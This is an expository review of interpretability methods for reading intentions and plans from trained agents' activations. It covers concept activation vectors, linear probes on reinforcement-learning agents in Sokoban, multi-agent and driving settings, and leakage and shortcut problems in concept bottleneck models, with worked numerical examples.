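Few agents have a concept layer, because most builders train a network only to do its task well. An observer who can record such an agent's activations can still search them for named intentions. On this view, an intention is a pattern in the activations of a trained network, and the concept is the name a person gives that pattern.

The main reason to look for intentions in a network's activations is that behaviour often reveals them too late. Someone watching a cook carry an onion can't tell which of two pots it is for until the routes to them diverge. If the network controlling the cook has already chosen a pot, its activations may differ depending on which one it chose. The activations may also contain a plan that the cook abandons before acting on it, which a recording of its moves would not show. Searching the activations also leaves the agent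 unchanged, whereas a concept bottleneck requires new training.

Concept activation vectors and probes require access to an agent's activations, so they cannot be used on people or on most programs that belong to somebody else. A person must also name the concepts and supply labelled examples. A pattern can be present in a network without affecting what the network does, so researchers who claim to have found an intention need to show that changing the pattern changes the agent's behaviour.

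### A direction for each concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised a way to test whether a trained image classifier uses a concept that was not among its training labels. Suppose a network recognises zebras, and a researcher wants to know whether it uses stripes to do so. The researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network. At any given layer, each picture produces a list of activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary with most of the striped pictures on one side and most of the random ones on the other. The concept activation vector, v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

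Moving the activations along v makes them more like those of striped pictures. The next step is to check whether this makes the network more confident that it has a zebra. If f(x) is the list of activations for picture x, and h is the part of the network that turns them into a score for "zebra", the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations start to move along v. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

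The same calculation works for an agent, with moves in place of classes. Suppose one layer of a cook's network has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the concept is "the left pot needs one more onion". In three situations where the concept applies, the activations are (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). In three where it doesn't, they are (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The line 4a₁ + 3a₂ = 10 separates the two groups, because 4a₁ + 3a₂ is 11, 14 and 13 for the first group and 7, 6 and 8 for the second. The direction at right angles to the line is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

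Now suppose the rest of the network computes the score for moving up as h = 2a₁ − a₂². The gradient is (2, −2a₂), so the sensitivity is S = 1.6 − 1.2a₂. Let a₂ be 0, 0.5, 1, 1 and 2 in five situations where the cook goes up. The sensitivities are then 1.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8. Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A sensitivity of 0.4 counts as much as one of 1.6, so the TCAV score measures how often moving towards the concept raises h, but not by how much.

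Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The test proved useful in an experiment with pictures of zebras, where the concept "dotted" failed at one layer despite high scores there, while "striped" had high scores at every layer where it passed.

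Some results were expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines. Others exposed associations in the training pictures. The concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, and "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts tested. The dumbbell finding took only 30 pictures per concept. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, aneurysms had a fairly high score for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and the doctor Kim and colleagues consulted wanted to reduce the weight it gave to aneurysms.

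Such explanations are hard to check because usually nobody knows what a network relies on. To make this possible to check, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly without them, so they used accuracy on pictures without captions to estimate how much each network relied on captions. TCAV scores closely matched this estimate. They also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect the output most, and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. People were right 52 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

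### Discovering concepts automatically

With TCAV, researchers can test only for concepts they have already thought of, such as stripes. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, a program that finds candidate concepts automatically. ACE takes 50 pictures of one class and cuts each into patches at three sizes to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It runs every patch through the network and groups patches with similar activations. It then drops the outliers from each group, treats each group as a concept, and ranks the concepts by TCAV score.

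The groups made sense to people. In one test, 30 participants had to find the odd one out among six patches, and they succeeded 99 per cent of the time with ACE's groups and 97 per cent with hand-labelled concepts. The network also relied on these groups to classify pictures. Removing the five top-ranked concepts made it misclassify more than 80 per cent of the pictures it had previously got right. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training pictures and found a jersey in 48. This is the same kind of shortcut as the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle.

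ACE does not name the groups it produces, and people do not always agree on a name. When participants described a group in one word, on average 56 per cent chose the most common word or a synonym. A more basic obstacle to using ACE on intentions is that it builds concepts from patches of an image, such as a jersey, and no patch of an Overcooked screen contains the intention to fill the left pot.

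Later methods, such as sparse autoencoders, search the activations directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features, which people then try to name. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations where these features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting concepts. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples remains a reasonable choice for a researcher who already knows which intention to look for.

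### The observer's concepts and the agent's

Ni and colleagues cite Ghorbani and colleagues, among others, when they introduce their intention concepts. The shared word "concept" can mislead, because each of the 44 concepts in Ni and colleagues' classifier is an output of the observer's own network. The classifier uses neither activation vectors nor automatic discovery.

When the observer gives "onion into the left pot" a probability of 0.85, that is the observer's prediction, and the cook may not compute anything like it. For example, the cook might follow a fixed rule of taking each onion to the nearest pot that isn't full. This cook has no variable for the left pot, but the observer can still learn to predict its destination very well. Finding out what the cook's network computes requires access to its activations.

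The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a finished network's activations. A linear probe has a list of weights w_k for each possible value k of the concept. It multiplies these by the activations g and adds up the results,

l_k = w_k · g

and then picks the value with the highest total. Its training labels can be the same as an intention classifier's, such as what the agent goes on to do. The two differ in what they receive, since the probe gets the agent's activations and the classifier gets the observer's view of the game.

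High probe accuracy by itself is weak evidence that the agent has computed anything relevant, because a probe may also succeed when the answer is easy to work out from the agent's observation. Researchers check for this with a baseline, usually an identical probe trained on the raw observation. A probe can also succeed because the agent nearly always does the same thing.

### A constant habit

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) tested whether agents represent where their partners are going. Three agents moved around a plane with three landmarks. Their reward was highest when each landmark had an agent near it and no agents collided, so each agent benefited from anticipating the other two. Each agent observed its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the other agents and the landmarks, and its network had two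 hidden layers of 128 units. After training the agents, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 time steps each. For each time step, they trained a linear probe to predict which landmark a given agent would be covering at the end of the episode.

The first probes were remarkably accurate. From the activations of one agent, they could predict agent 3's final landmark almost perfectly, which looks like insight into a partner's intentions. But agent 3 had a favourite landmark. The table shows where each agent ended up in the 48 per cent of episodes in which the three agents covered all three landmarks:

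| Final position | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At landmark 1 | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| At landmark 2 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| At landmark 3 | 1% | 0% | 99% |

A probe that always predicted "landmark 3", regardless of the activations, would have been right about agent 3 in 99 per cent of these episodes. A constant prediction would also have been right for the other two agents about three quarters of the time.

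The agents themselves depended on these habits. Matiisen and colleagues paired each agent with two simple programs that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one landmark free. Agent 3 covered the free landmark in 78 per cent of episodes when it was landmark 3, but in only 5 per cent when it was landmark 1 and 2 per cent when it was landmark 2. An agent that worked out where its partners were heading should have done much better on landmarks 1 and 2.

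To remove the habits, the researchers shuffled the order of the agents in every training episode, so that no agent could rely on a partner always going to the same place. Probes on the first hidden layer now predicted a partner's landmark with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and were more accurate than probes on the raw observation or the second hidden layer. Agents trained this way also succeeded about as often with the fixed programs as with each other.

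This is more convincing, since the network must have transformed the observation in a way that made the partner's destination easier to read. That transformation may have been simple, though. The probes beat chance from the first time step, when the agents had barely moved and there was little behaviour to interpret. A first layer that computed roughly how far each partner was from each landmark might give the same result, because partners often go to a landmark nearby. The baseline would not reveal this, because a linear probe cannot compute distances from raw coordinates. Matiisen and colleagues claim only that their result is a building block of intention reading. They did not change the activations to see whether an agent would then choose a different landmark.

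### Plans in Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did make that kind of change in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which provides the strongest evidence that a probe can detect what an agent intends. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

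The agent is model-free, meaning its builders gave it no explicit model of how the game works and no procedure for searching through future moves. Its network has three layers, each with a memory arranged like the board, with 32 activations for every square. The network runs its computation three times before each move. Other researchers had noticed that agents of this design solve more puzzles if they have extra time before moving. Planning could explain this, but so could learned rules of thumb.

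Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would need two concepts for every square:

- Agent approach direction: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- Box push direction: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept can be up, down, left, right or never. Like the labels Ni and colleagues use, the true values come from what happens later in the game. If the next box to leave a square goes left, the square's box push direction is "left" until that push. It then changes to the direction of the next push from that square, or to "never" if there isn't one.

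The smallest probe received only the 32 activations for the square in question and had five possible answers, so it had 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A larger one also received the activations of the eight surrounding squares and had 1,440 weights. Small probes matter because a large one can compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that powerful probes can memorise quirks of the data and fit relationships that the network under study does not use.

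Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Since the agent never visits most squares again, a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never". They therefore scored the probes by macro F1, the average of separate scores for each of the five answers, because a probe that always answers "never" does badly on the other four.

Probes on the agent's activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board, for both concepts and at all three layers. The larger probe was barely better than the smaller one on activations, but much better on the board. The agent therefore stores information about a square at that square's position in the network.

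The baseline is easy to beat, however. The small baseline probe receives the contents of one square and the larger one receives nine, so neither has information about a box on the far side of the board. The comparison shows that the network has combined information from elsewhere into something that predicts the future, but not that it compares possible routes.

### How the plans form

When Bush and colleagues drew the small probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In one puzzle, the arrows first traced an obvious route that would not have worked, then a longer one that did. In another, the agent reassigned a box to a different target.

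Those early arrows are interesting because the training labels record only what the agent eventually does, not the plans it abandons. If the probe predicts a route that the agent later gives up, the prediction counts as an error. Next-interaction labels likewise miss the intention of a cook who turns back from a full pot. But over thousands of games, the probe has learned which activations usually come before a push to the left. When those activations appear and the push doesn't follow, one explanation is that the agent planned it and changed its mind, though in a single case a mistake by the probe would look the same.

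Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' scores rose with the number of rounds, as expected if the agent was improving its plan. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode both concepts well from its final layer.

### Changing the plan

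The next experiment tested whether the agent acts on these patterns. A probe's weights for "left" form a direction in the 32 activations for a square. Adding them to the activations should make the network represent "left" at that square:

g′ = g + w_left

Grupen could overwrite concepts directly because the concepts had their own layer. Here the concepts share activations with everything else the network stores, so researchers have to shift the activations along a direction the probe has found.

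Bush and colleagues designed puzzles that have a short solution and a slightly different long one. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by either of two paths. In the other set, there were two routes for pushing one of the boxes. The agent normally took the short way. The researchers added the direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the direction that led along it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they did the same with random directions of similar size. Each set had 200 puzzles, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and these were the success rates:

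| Layer | Agent's path, probe's directions | Agent's path, random directions | Box's route, probe's directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent took the worse route because the researchers had changed what it represented, and it still solved the puzzle. An intervention that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to produce both results so often. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the arrows also shifted to the long route before the agent walked it.

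The random directions did better than one might expect. For the agent's path at layer 3, their success rate averaged 27.8 per cent over five attempts, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. That is possible only if at least one attempt worked in more than two thirds of the puzzles. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short path can be enough to send the agent the other way. The box's route at layer 3 is therefore the most persuasive case, because random directions hardly ever worked there and the probe's directions worked four times in five.

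Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them guide its actions. The interventions are good evidence that plans guide the agent's actions. The evidence for evaluation is weaker, mainly examples in which the plan's arrows moved away from a bad route. The researchers also found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different design and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Sokoban suits the method unusually well because its plans can be represented as one arrow per square and the network's memory has the same layout as the board.

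### Predicting other cars

Driving is a harder test because a car's plan depends on what other drivers will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three driving networks for the future positions of the car itself and of other vehicles. One network had learned by copying recorded human driving, another had learned by trial and error in a simulator, and the third was a recent system that predicts the paths of many vehicles together. The researchers took the recordings from a Waymo dataset and removed scenes with traffic lights or overpasses.

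The probes used an eight-by-eight grid of the area around the car and predicted which cell a vehicle would occupy after one, two, three and four seconds. In the version that Jeon and colleagues used to study collisions, each cell is 12.5 metres across, so a vehicle could change speed or drift towards the next lane without leaving its cell. The baseline was again a probe on the raw input.

Probes on the copying network predicted the car's own future position with an F1 score above 50 per cent, but their score for other vehicles stayed below 10 per cent. With the full training set, the probes for other vehicles beat the baseline by about six points at one second ahead and by less than two points at four seconds. Probes on the trial-and-error network beat the baseline by a similar margin at one second but did not beat it at four, although this network drove much better and collided with other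 vehicles about a third as often. Driving well in the simulator therefore did not require much information about other vehicles that a linear probe could detect.

Jeon and colleagues then looked at the seconds before a collision. If the network had detected the danger early, the probe should have shown unusually strong signals near the car well before impact. In the copying network, the signals were still weak and scattered at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became strong near the car only in the last second. The trial-and-error network showed a similar pattern, but there were few collisions to study. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the networks detect the critical vehicle too late to avoid it.

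That may be right, but the lack of early signals could also reflect the limits of the probes. A probe with an F1 score below 10 per cent misses most of what happens even in ordinary traffic, and the network might encode an early warning in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The analysis also compares collisions with average driving. Comparing them with near misses would be more informative, since it could show whether the signals come earlier when the car avoids a collision.

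### Correcting a prediction

To test whether these predictions affect the car's plan, Jeon and colleagues adapted the Sokoban method. They selected another vehicle, took its activations in an early layer, and added the probe's direction for a different future position. Then they used a probe on a later layer to read where the car itself planned to go. In some scenes they moved the other vehicle's predicted position into the car's path, to see whether the plan would change to avoid it. In others, the network had mispredicted the other vehicle, and they supplied the correct position to see whether the plan improved. The numbers of successes were:

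| Network | Vehicle moved into the car's path | Wrong prediction corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human driving | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| Trial and error | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| Predicting many vehicles | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

Corrections helped in 20 of 34 cases overall, so the car's plan depends to some extent on what the network predicts about others. The trial-and-error network's perfect score comes from only five scenes. The copying network often changed its route in response to an intervention, but it sped up in only 4 of the 15 cases where it should have.

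All these successes are changes in the plan decoded with the later probe. Jeon and colleagues did not measure how often the car collided when it drove on with the corrected prediction, whereas an intervention on the Sokoban agent succeeded only if the agent carried out its new plan. Jeon and colleagues show a few scenes in which they added the direction for a random position. The plan sometimes stayed the same and sometimes began to zigzag. Without success rates for random positions, it is hard to know how many of the 20 improvements came from the correct information.

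Jeon and colleagues also removed all the other vehicles from a scene, which should have made driving easier, but the car left the road more often and made less progress towards its goal. They suspect that the recordings contain too few cars driving alone. A network may therefore depend on the surrounding vehicles without predicting what their drivers intend.

### Language models

Researchers have begun to use probes to look for plans in language models, which write text one word or part of a word at a time. *ParaScopes* (2025) credits earlier work from the same year with finding planned rhymes in a model's activations, and Marks and colleagues with showing that a model can represent a goal that guides what it writes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes at the end of one line of verse to predict the rhyming word to come. It uses ordinary text as a control and compares the probes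 with a baseline based only on word frequency, which guards against the kind of constant guess that made the first landmark probes' results misleading. For models trained to write out plans, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses separate probes for whether an action is valid and for each fact about the current state. Evidence for plans that reach further ahead is less clear. *Internal Planning in Language Models* used two-layer probes to predict a model's later activations from its earlier ones, and the results were inconclusive. A linear probe could not have extracted more from the same activations, because a two-layer probe can compute anything a linear probe can.

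## Whether a concept means what its name says

A classifier can be right about "onion into the left pot" on nine trips out of ten without using the cook's behaviour, if the left pot is the obvious one to fill or the cook nearly always uses it. The classifier's output may also carry information that the concept's name doesn't mention, and one name may cover two strategies that call for different responses. Overall accuracy can hide all of these faults. Most of the evidence about them comes from image classifiers, because researchers have seldom tested intention concepts for them.

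### Reading the pot instead of the cook

Most cooks finish a nearly full pot before starting an empty one, so a network can learn to predict "onion into the left pot" whenever the left pot holds two onions and the cook is carrying another. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it gives the right answer in most training examples but relies on something other than what the concept's name refers to. It fails when a cook walks past the left pot to start a soup in the right one, which is when the partner most needs a warning.

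The contents of a pot can also be legitimate evidence. In the tomato kitchen that Yang and colleagues use, a soup needs one onion and two tomatoes, two onions and one tomato, or one of each. A pot with one onion and one tomato fits all three recipes, and a partner's trip to the tomato dispenser then points to the recipe with two tomatoes. A good observer uses both the pot and the trip. A network has taken a shortcut if its answer would be the same whichever dispenser the partner visited.

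Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for this kind of fault in bird classifiers by using saliency maps to find which parts of a photograph affected each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly reports that networks could predict the length of a bird's bill without needing the bill to be visible. Such predictions are easy because every bird of a species has the same concept labels in training, so a network that recognises the species can infer the leg colour. However, the maps are weaker evidence than they look, and Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks.

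Aru, Labash and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mind the Gap* that shortcuts could explain many apparent successes of learned theory of mind, because the tasks have been too narrow. They recommend more open-ended environments and closer study of what the networks represent. A similar objection applies to scores in the game Overcooked. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added to training situations that a program might meet with an unfamiliar partner. They concluded that programs fail with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked largely because they reach unfamiliar states, and that the original game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. A program can score better with unfamiliar partners in the original game without getting better at inferring what they intend.

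More varied practice partners should weaken a shortcut, since a pot's contents predict little if some cooks prefer the emptier pot. Ni and colleagues randomise the reward a cook gets for putting onions in pots, but the reward doesn't depend on which pot the cook uses, so any preference between pots has to arise by chance in training.

### A forecast that never changes

If a cook takes nine onions in ten to the left pot, a classifier can give that pot a probability of 0.9 on every trip and be well calibrated. But the partner will never get a warning about a trip to the right pot. The classifier's average cross-entropy loss for that concept is 0.33, so a classifier must do better than 0.33 to show that it has learned anything about individual trips. Matiisen and colleagues' first probes had a similar problem with an agent that nearly always went to the same landmark.

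A long concept list inflates the accuracy figures further. At most one of Ni and colleagues' 44 labels is 1 at any step, so a classifier that predicts 0 for every label gets at least 43 of them right, an accuracy of at least 97.7 per cent.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) uses a stricter measure, which counts a prediction as correct only if every concept is right. One of the paper's bird classifiers got all 112 attributes right in just 48.1 per cent of photographs. If its errors were independent, that would correspond to 99.3 per cent accuracy on the average attribute. A model that always answered "no" would score close to zero on this measure, but one that always answered "left pot" could still score well if the cook almost always used that pot. Scoring each concept separately and comparing the result with the best constant guess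 would reveal this.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's predicted value carries information beyond the named concept. Suppose any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes for the concept "onion into the left pot". A network might output 0.81 when the cook will fetch a dish afterwards and 0.83 when the cook will fetch another onion. A person reading the screen sees the same intention in both cases, but a later part of the system can learn to tell the two plans apart from the difference.

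Joint training encourages such codes because they can lower the loss on the final answer by far more than they raise the concept loss. If 82 per cent of these onions end up in the left pot, outputting 0.81 or 0.83 instead of 0.82 raises the average concept loss by about 0.0003. A code that distinguishes two equally likely plans can lower the loss on the final answer by up to ln 2, or 0.69. Havasi and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier with concepts for fur and a tail, which cats and dogs share. If the network makes "fur" slightly more probable for cats and "tail" slightly more probable for dogs, the next layer can distinguish the two animals.

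To detect leakage, Margeloiu and colleagues trained networks to grade knee x-rays using only one concept each, and compared them with a model given that concept's true value. The root-mean-square error in the grade ranged from 0.44 to 0.50 for the jointly trained networks, and from 0.59 to 0.80 for the model with the true values. Since the predicted concepts led to more accurate grades than the true values did, they must have carried information beyond the concept itself. With all ten concepts, the joint network's error was 0.42, hardly better than with one, while the error of the model with the true values fell to 0.16.

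Margeloiu and colleagues blamed joint training and suggested that independent training might be the only satisfactory scheme. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the concept network learned without knowledge of the final task. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained the network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The correct answer to both was always "no", so the correct answers could not help decide whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, using the two predicted probabilities, got this right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

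The probability reflects how far a picture lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others, so small differences in the probability reveal which digit the picture shows. Even concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information in this way, and using more of these concepts leaked more information.

Ni and colleagues also train their intention networks without reference to the later choice of policy, so training does not reward the networks for developing a code. The digit experiment suggests that the networks' probabilities may carry extra information anyway, and this could affect which policy the selection rule chooses. If one cluster's network gives a concept a probability of 0.81 and the global network gives it 0.83 at every step, the divergence is only 0.0014 per step but adds up to 0.55 over a 400-step game. That could decide between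 two clusters that otherwise tie. The choice may well be good, but the named intention would not explain it.

Leakage can also interfere with corrections. When Havasi and colleagues trained a bird classifier jointly with λ = 0.01, it classified the species correctly in 82.1 per cent of photographs but predicted all the attributes correctly in 0.1 per cent. In joint networks, accuracy fell quickly as the researchers replaced predicted attributes with true ones, because changing a predicted 0.81 to 1 erases whatever information the 0.81 encoded. Koh and colleagues had found that corrections helped, so leakage does not always have this effect.

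### Hard concepts

The most direct remedy is to pass on only a yes or a no for each concept, so that 0.81 and 0.83 both become 1. Researchers call these yes-or-no values hard concepts and the probabilities soft concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested both on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the answer. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give.

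In the bird experiments of Havasi and colleagues, the network with hard concepts predicted every attribute correctly in 68.0 per cent of photographs, compared with 48.1 per cent for the best soft version. Its species accuracy was lower, at 79.5 per cent compared with 82.7. They traced part of this gap to the way the network predicts each concept separately, which lets it give a high probability to two concepts that exclude each other. When they had it predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones, the share of photographs with every attribute correct rose to 81.4 per cent and species accuracy to 81.7.

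The same change could help an intention classifier, because a network with separate outputs can give "onion into the left pot" and "onion into the right pot" a probability of 0.6 each, even though they cannot both be the next interaction.

A cut-off at 0.5 would discard useful uncertainty, since a partner should treat 0.55 and 0.95 differently. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by drawing 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities and averaging the resulting answers. A probability of 0.55 produces a yes in about 110 sets. The later network is trained on true concept values, so it cannot learn a code based on small differences in probability.

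Hard concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about a digit. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak. A list of 44 intentions allows many combinations that could leak information in this way.

### Measures of leakage

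A leaking network can be very accurate, so researchers have looked for ways to measure leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a network that improves its answers by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". To measure leakage, the paper compares how well the predicted concepts and the true ones predict the answer. It starts with the concepts least related to the answer, where any predictive power is suspicious, and gradually adds the others. The score is the sum of the amounts by which the predicted concepts outperform the true ones.

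Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate the extra information that the concept layer contains about the answer. They tested this mainly on synthetic data, and the estimate's stability depended on the classifier used to make it.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two kinds of leakage for four types of concept network. Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 on the first and 0.012 on the second. A version that represents each concept as a list of numbers scored 0.098 and 0.024, which fits the warning from Almudévar and colleagues that richer representations may leak more. These figures come from a single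 training run.

One network in that comparison had leakage scores of 0.002 and zero, but only because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not evidence that a network uses its concepts.

One could apply such a measure to the cook by taking the partner's cluster as the answer and testing whether the predicted intentions reveal more about the cluster than the actual next interactions do. They probably would, because a network that has observed a cook favouring the left pot should give that pot a higher probability, which also reveals what kind of cook it is. The measure would count this legitimate use of the past as leakage, so a high score would need further investigation.

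### Directions that change and overlap

Concept activation vectors with the same name can point in different directions. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested whether a concept's vectors are consistent across layers and whether they are entangled with those for other concepts. They found that inconsistency and entanglement can both make explanations misleading. In a skin-cancer task, the choice of examples without the concept also strongly affected what the vector meant.

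The two-activation cook illustrates entanglement. Its vector for the fact "the left pot needs one more onion" was (0.8, 0.6). Suppose its vector for the intention "onion into the left pot" is (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, so moving the activations one unit towards the intention also moves them 0.96 units towards the fact. If the cook then behaves differently, the experimenter cannot tell whether the intention or the fact caused the change.

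Inconsistency arises because layers transform their inputs unevenly. If the next layer responds to an activation only above 1, raising that activation from 0 to 0.8 changes nothing there, while raising it from 2 to 2.8 has a full effect. No single direction in the next layer matches the original one in both cases.

Concept whitening does not completely remove entanglement. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit was less than four, and named two of its axes "is a one" and "is a two". They could still predict any of the concepts "one", "two" and "three" from any of the axes they examined. Each axis summarises a larger set of numbers, which can carry information that the summary omits, and uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend minimising mutual information instead, at least for concepts that should be independent.

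### Missing concepts

A cook who puts an onion on the counter may be passing it to the partner or only freeing their hands. The partner should pick it up in the first case and leave it in the second. If the list of concepts has only "onion on the counter", both strategies get the same name.

A missing concept also makes leakage more likely. Mahinpei and colleagues made up a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer was yes if at least two of the concepts were yes. They gave a jointly trained network only two of the three. Those two disagree in half the cases, and the missing concept then decides the answer, so the two alone can't predict it better than chance. This limits their best possible AUC, the probability of ranking a random yes case above a random no case, to 0.875. The network scored 0.999 because it had encoded the missing concept in its values for the other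 two.

Giving the network a spare, unnamed unit did not solve this, because the unit did not reliably learn the missing concept and sometimes carried information about the named ones. A residual therefore cannot be assumed to capture only what the named concepts leave out, unless training also forces it to be independent of them.

Havasi and colleagues had more success by combining hard concepts with a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no variables. On bird and hospital data with some concepts withheld, the side channel recovered the accuracy the hard concepts had lost. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* cites their paper for the claim that side channels make corrections less effective, but the results in Havasi and colleagues' paper mostly contradict this. On the hospital data, corrections worked as well as they did with a complete list of concepts. On the bird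 data, they worked less well only when the experimenters corrected one or two groups of attributes.

The side channel also lets them estimate how complete a list is. If y is the answer, c the named concepts and x the input, their completeness score is

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information. Suppose every onion on the counter has the same label, half of them are meant for the partner, and the cook's behaviour always shows which. The label then provides none of the one bit that the partner needs, so C = 0. Adding "pass an onion" to the list raises C to 1.

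A list can score 1 for completeness and still have something missing. The list for the birds scored 1, but supplying the true values of further attributes could still improve accuracy, because a photograph may not show details such as the colour of the belly. An intention that has not yet affected the cook's movements is hidden in the same way.

### Choosing concepts by the decisions they affect

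The selection method of Raman and colleagues, which separates states that require different actions, could also help decide which intentions to list. Suppose a partner is carrying an onion. If it is for the left pot, the observer can expect 20 points of future reward from fetching a dish and 14 from fetching an onion. If it is for the right pot, the figures are 12 and 19. The larger difference between the two cases is 8 points, for fetching a dish, so a list that groups both under "onion into a pot" has an error of at least 8.

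Their algorithm samples states from recorded play and calculates the largest gap, D, for every pair. It then picks at most k concepts so as to minimize

Σ D(s, s′) (1 − Y(s, s′))

where Y is 1 if the chosen concepts separate states s and s′, and 0 if they do not. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75 per cent of the pairs in which the existing policy takes different actions. Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which always separates the pairs with the largest differences first, finds the list with the smallest possible error. They relaxed that rule in their experiments, so the proof does not cover the results.

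Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on balancing a pole (CartPole), fetching a key to open a door (MiniGrid), two Atari games and a simulation of insulin dosing, keeping a quarter of the candidate concepts each time. The alternative methods chose concepts at random, took those that varied most, or added concepts one by one according to how well they explained the Q values. The table gives the algorithm's gain in reward over the best alternative. For the last column, they deliberately undertrained the networks and corrected half of the concepts.

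| Environment | Perfectly predicted concepts | Half the concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 28% | 87% |
| Pong | not the best | 4% |
| Boxing | 5% | 0.5% |
| Insulin dosing | 44% | not tested |

The gains are large in three environments and small or absent in the two Atari games. In Pong, the algorithm did poorly with perfect concepts but was among the best when a network had to predict them. Good selection cannot make up for poor predictions. In CartPole, the reward reached only 43 out of 100 with predictors that were 85 per cent accurate, but 77 with three concepts predicted with 95 per cent accuracy.

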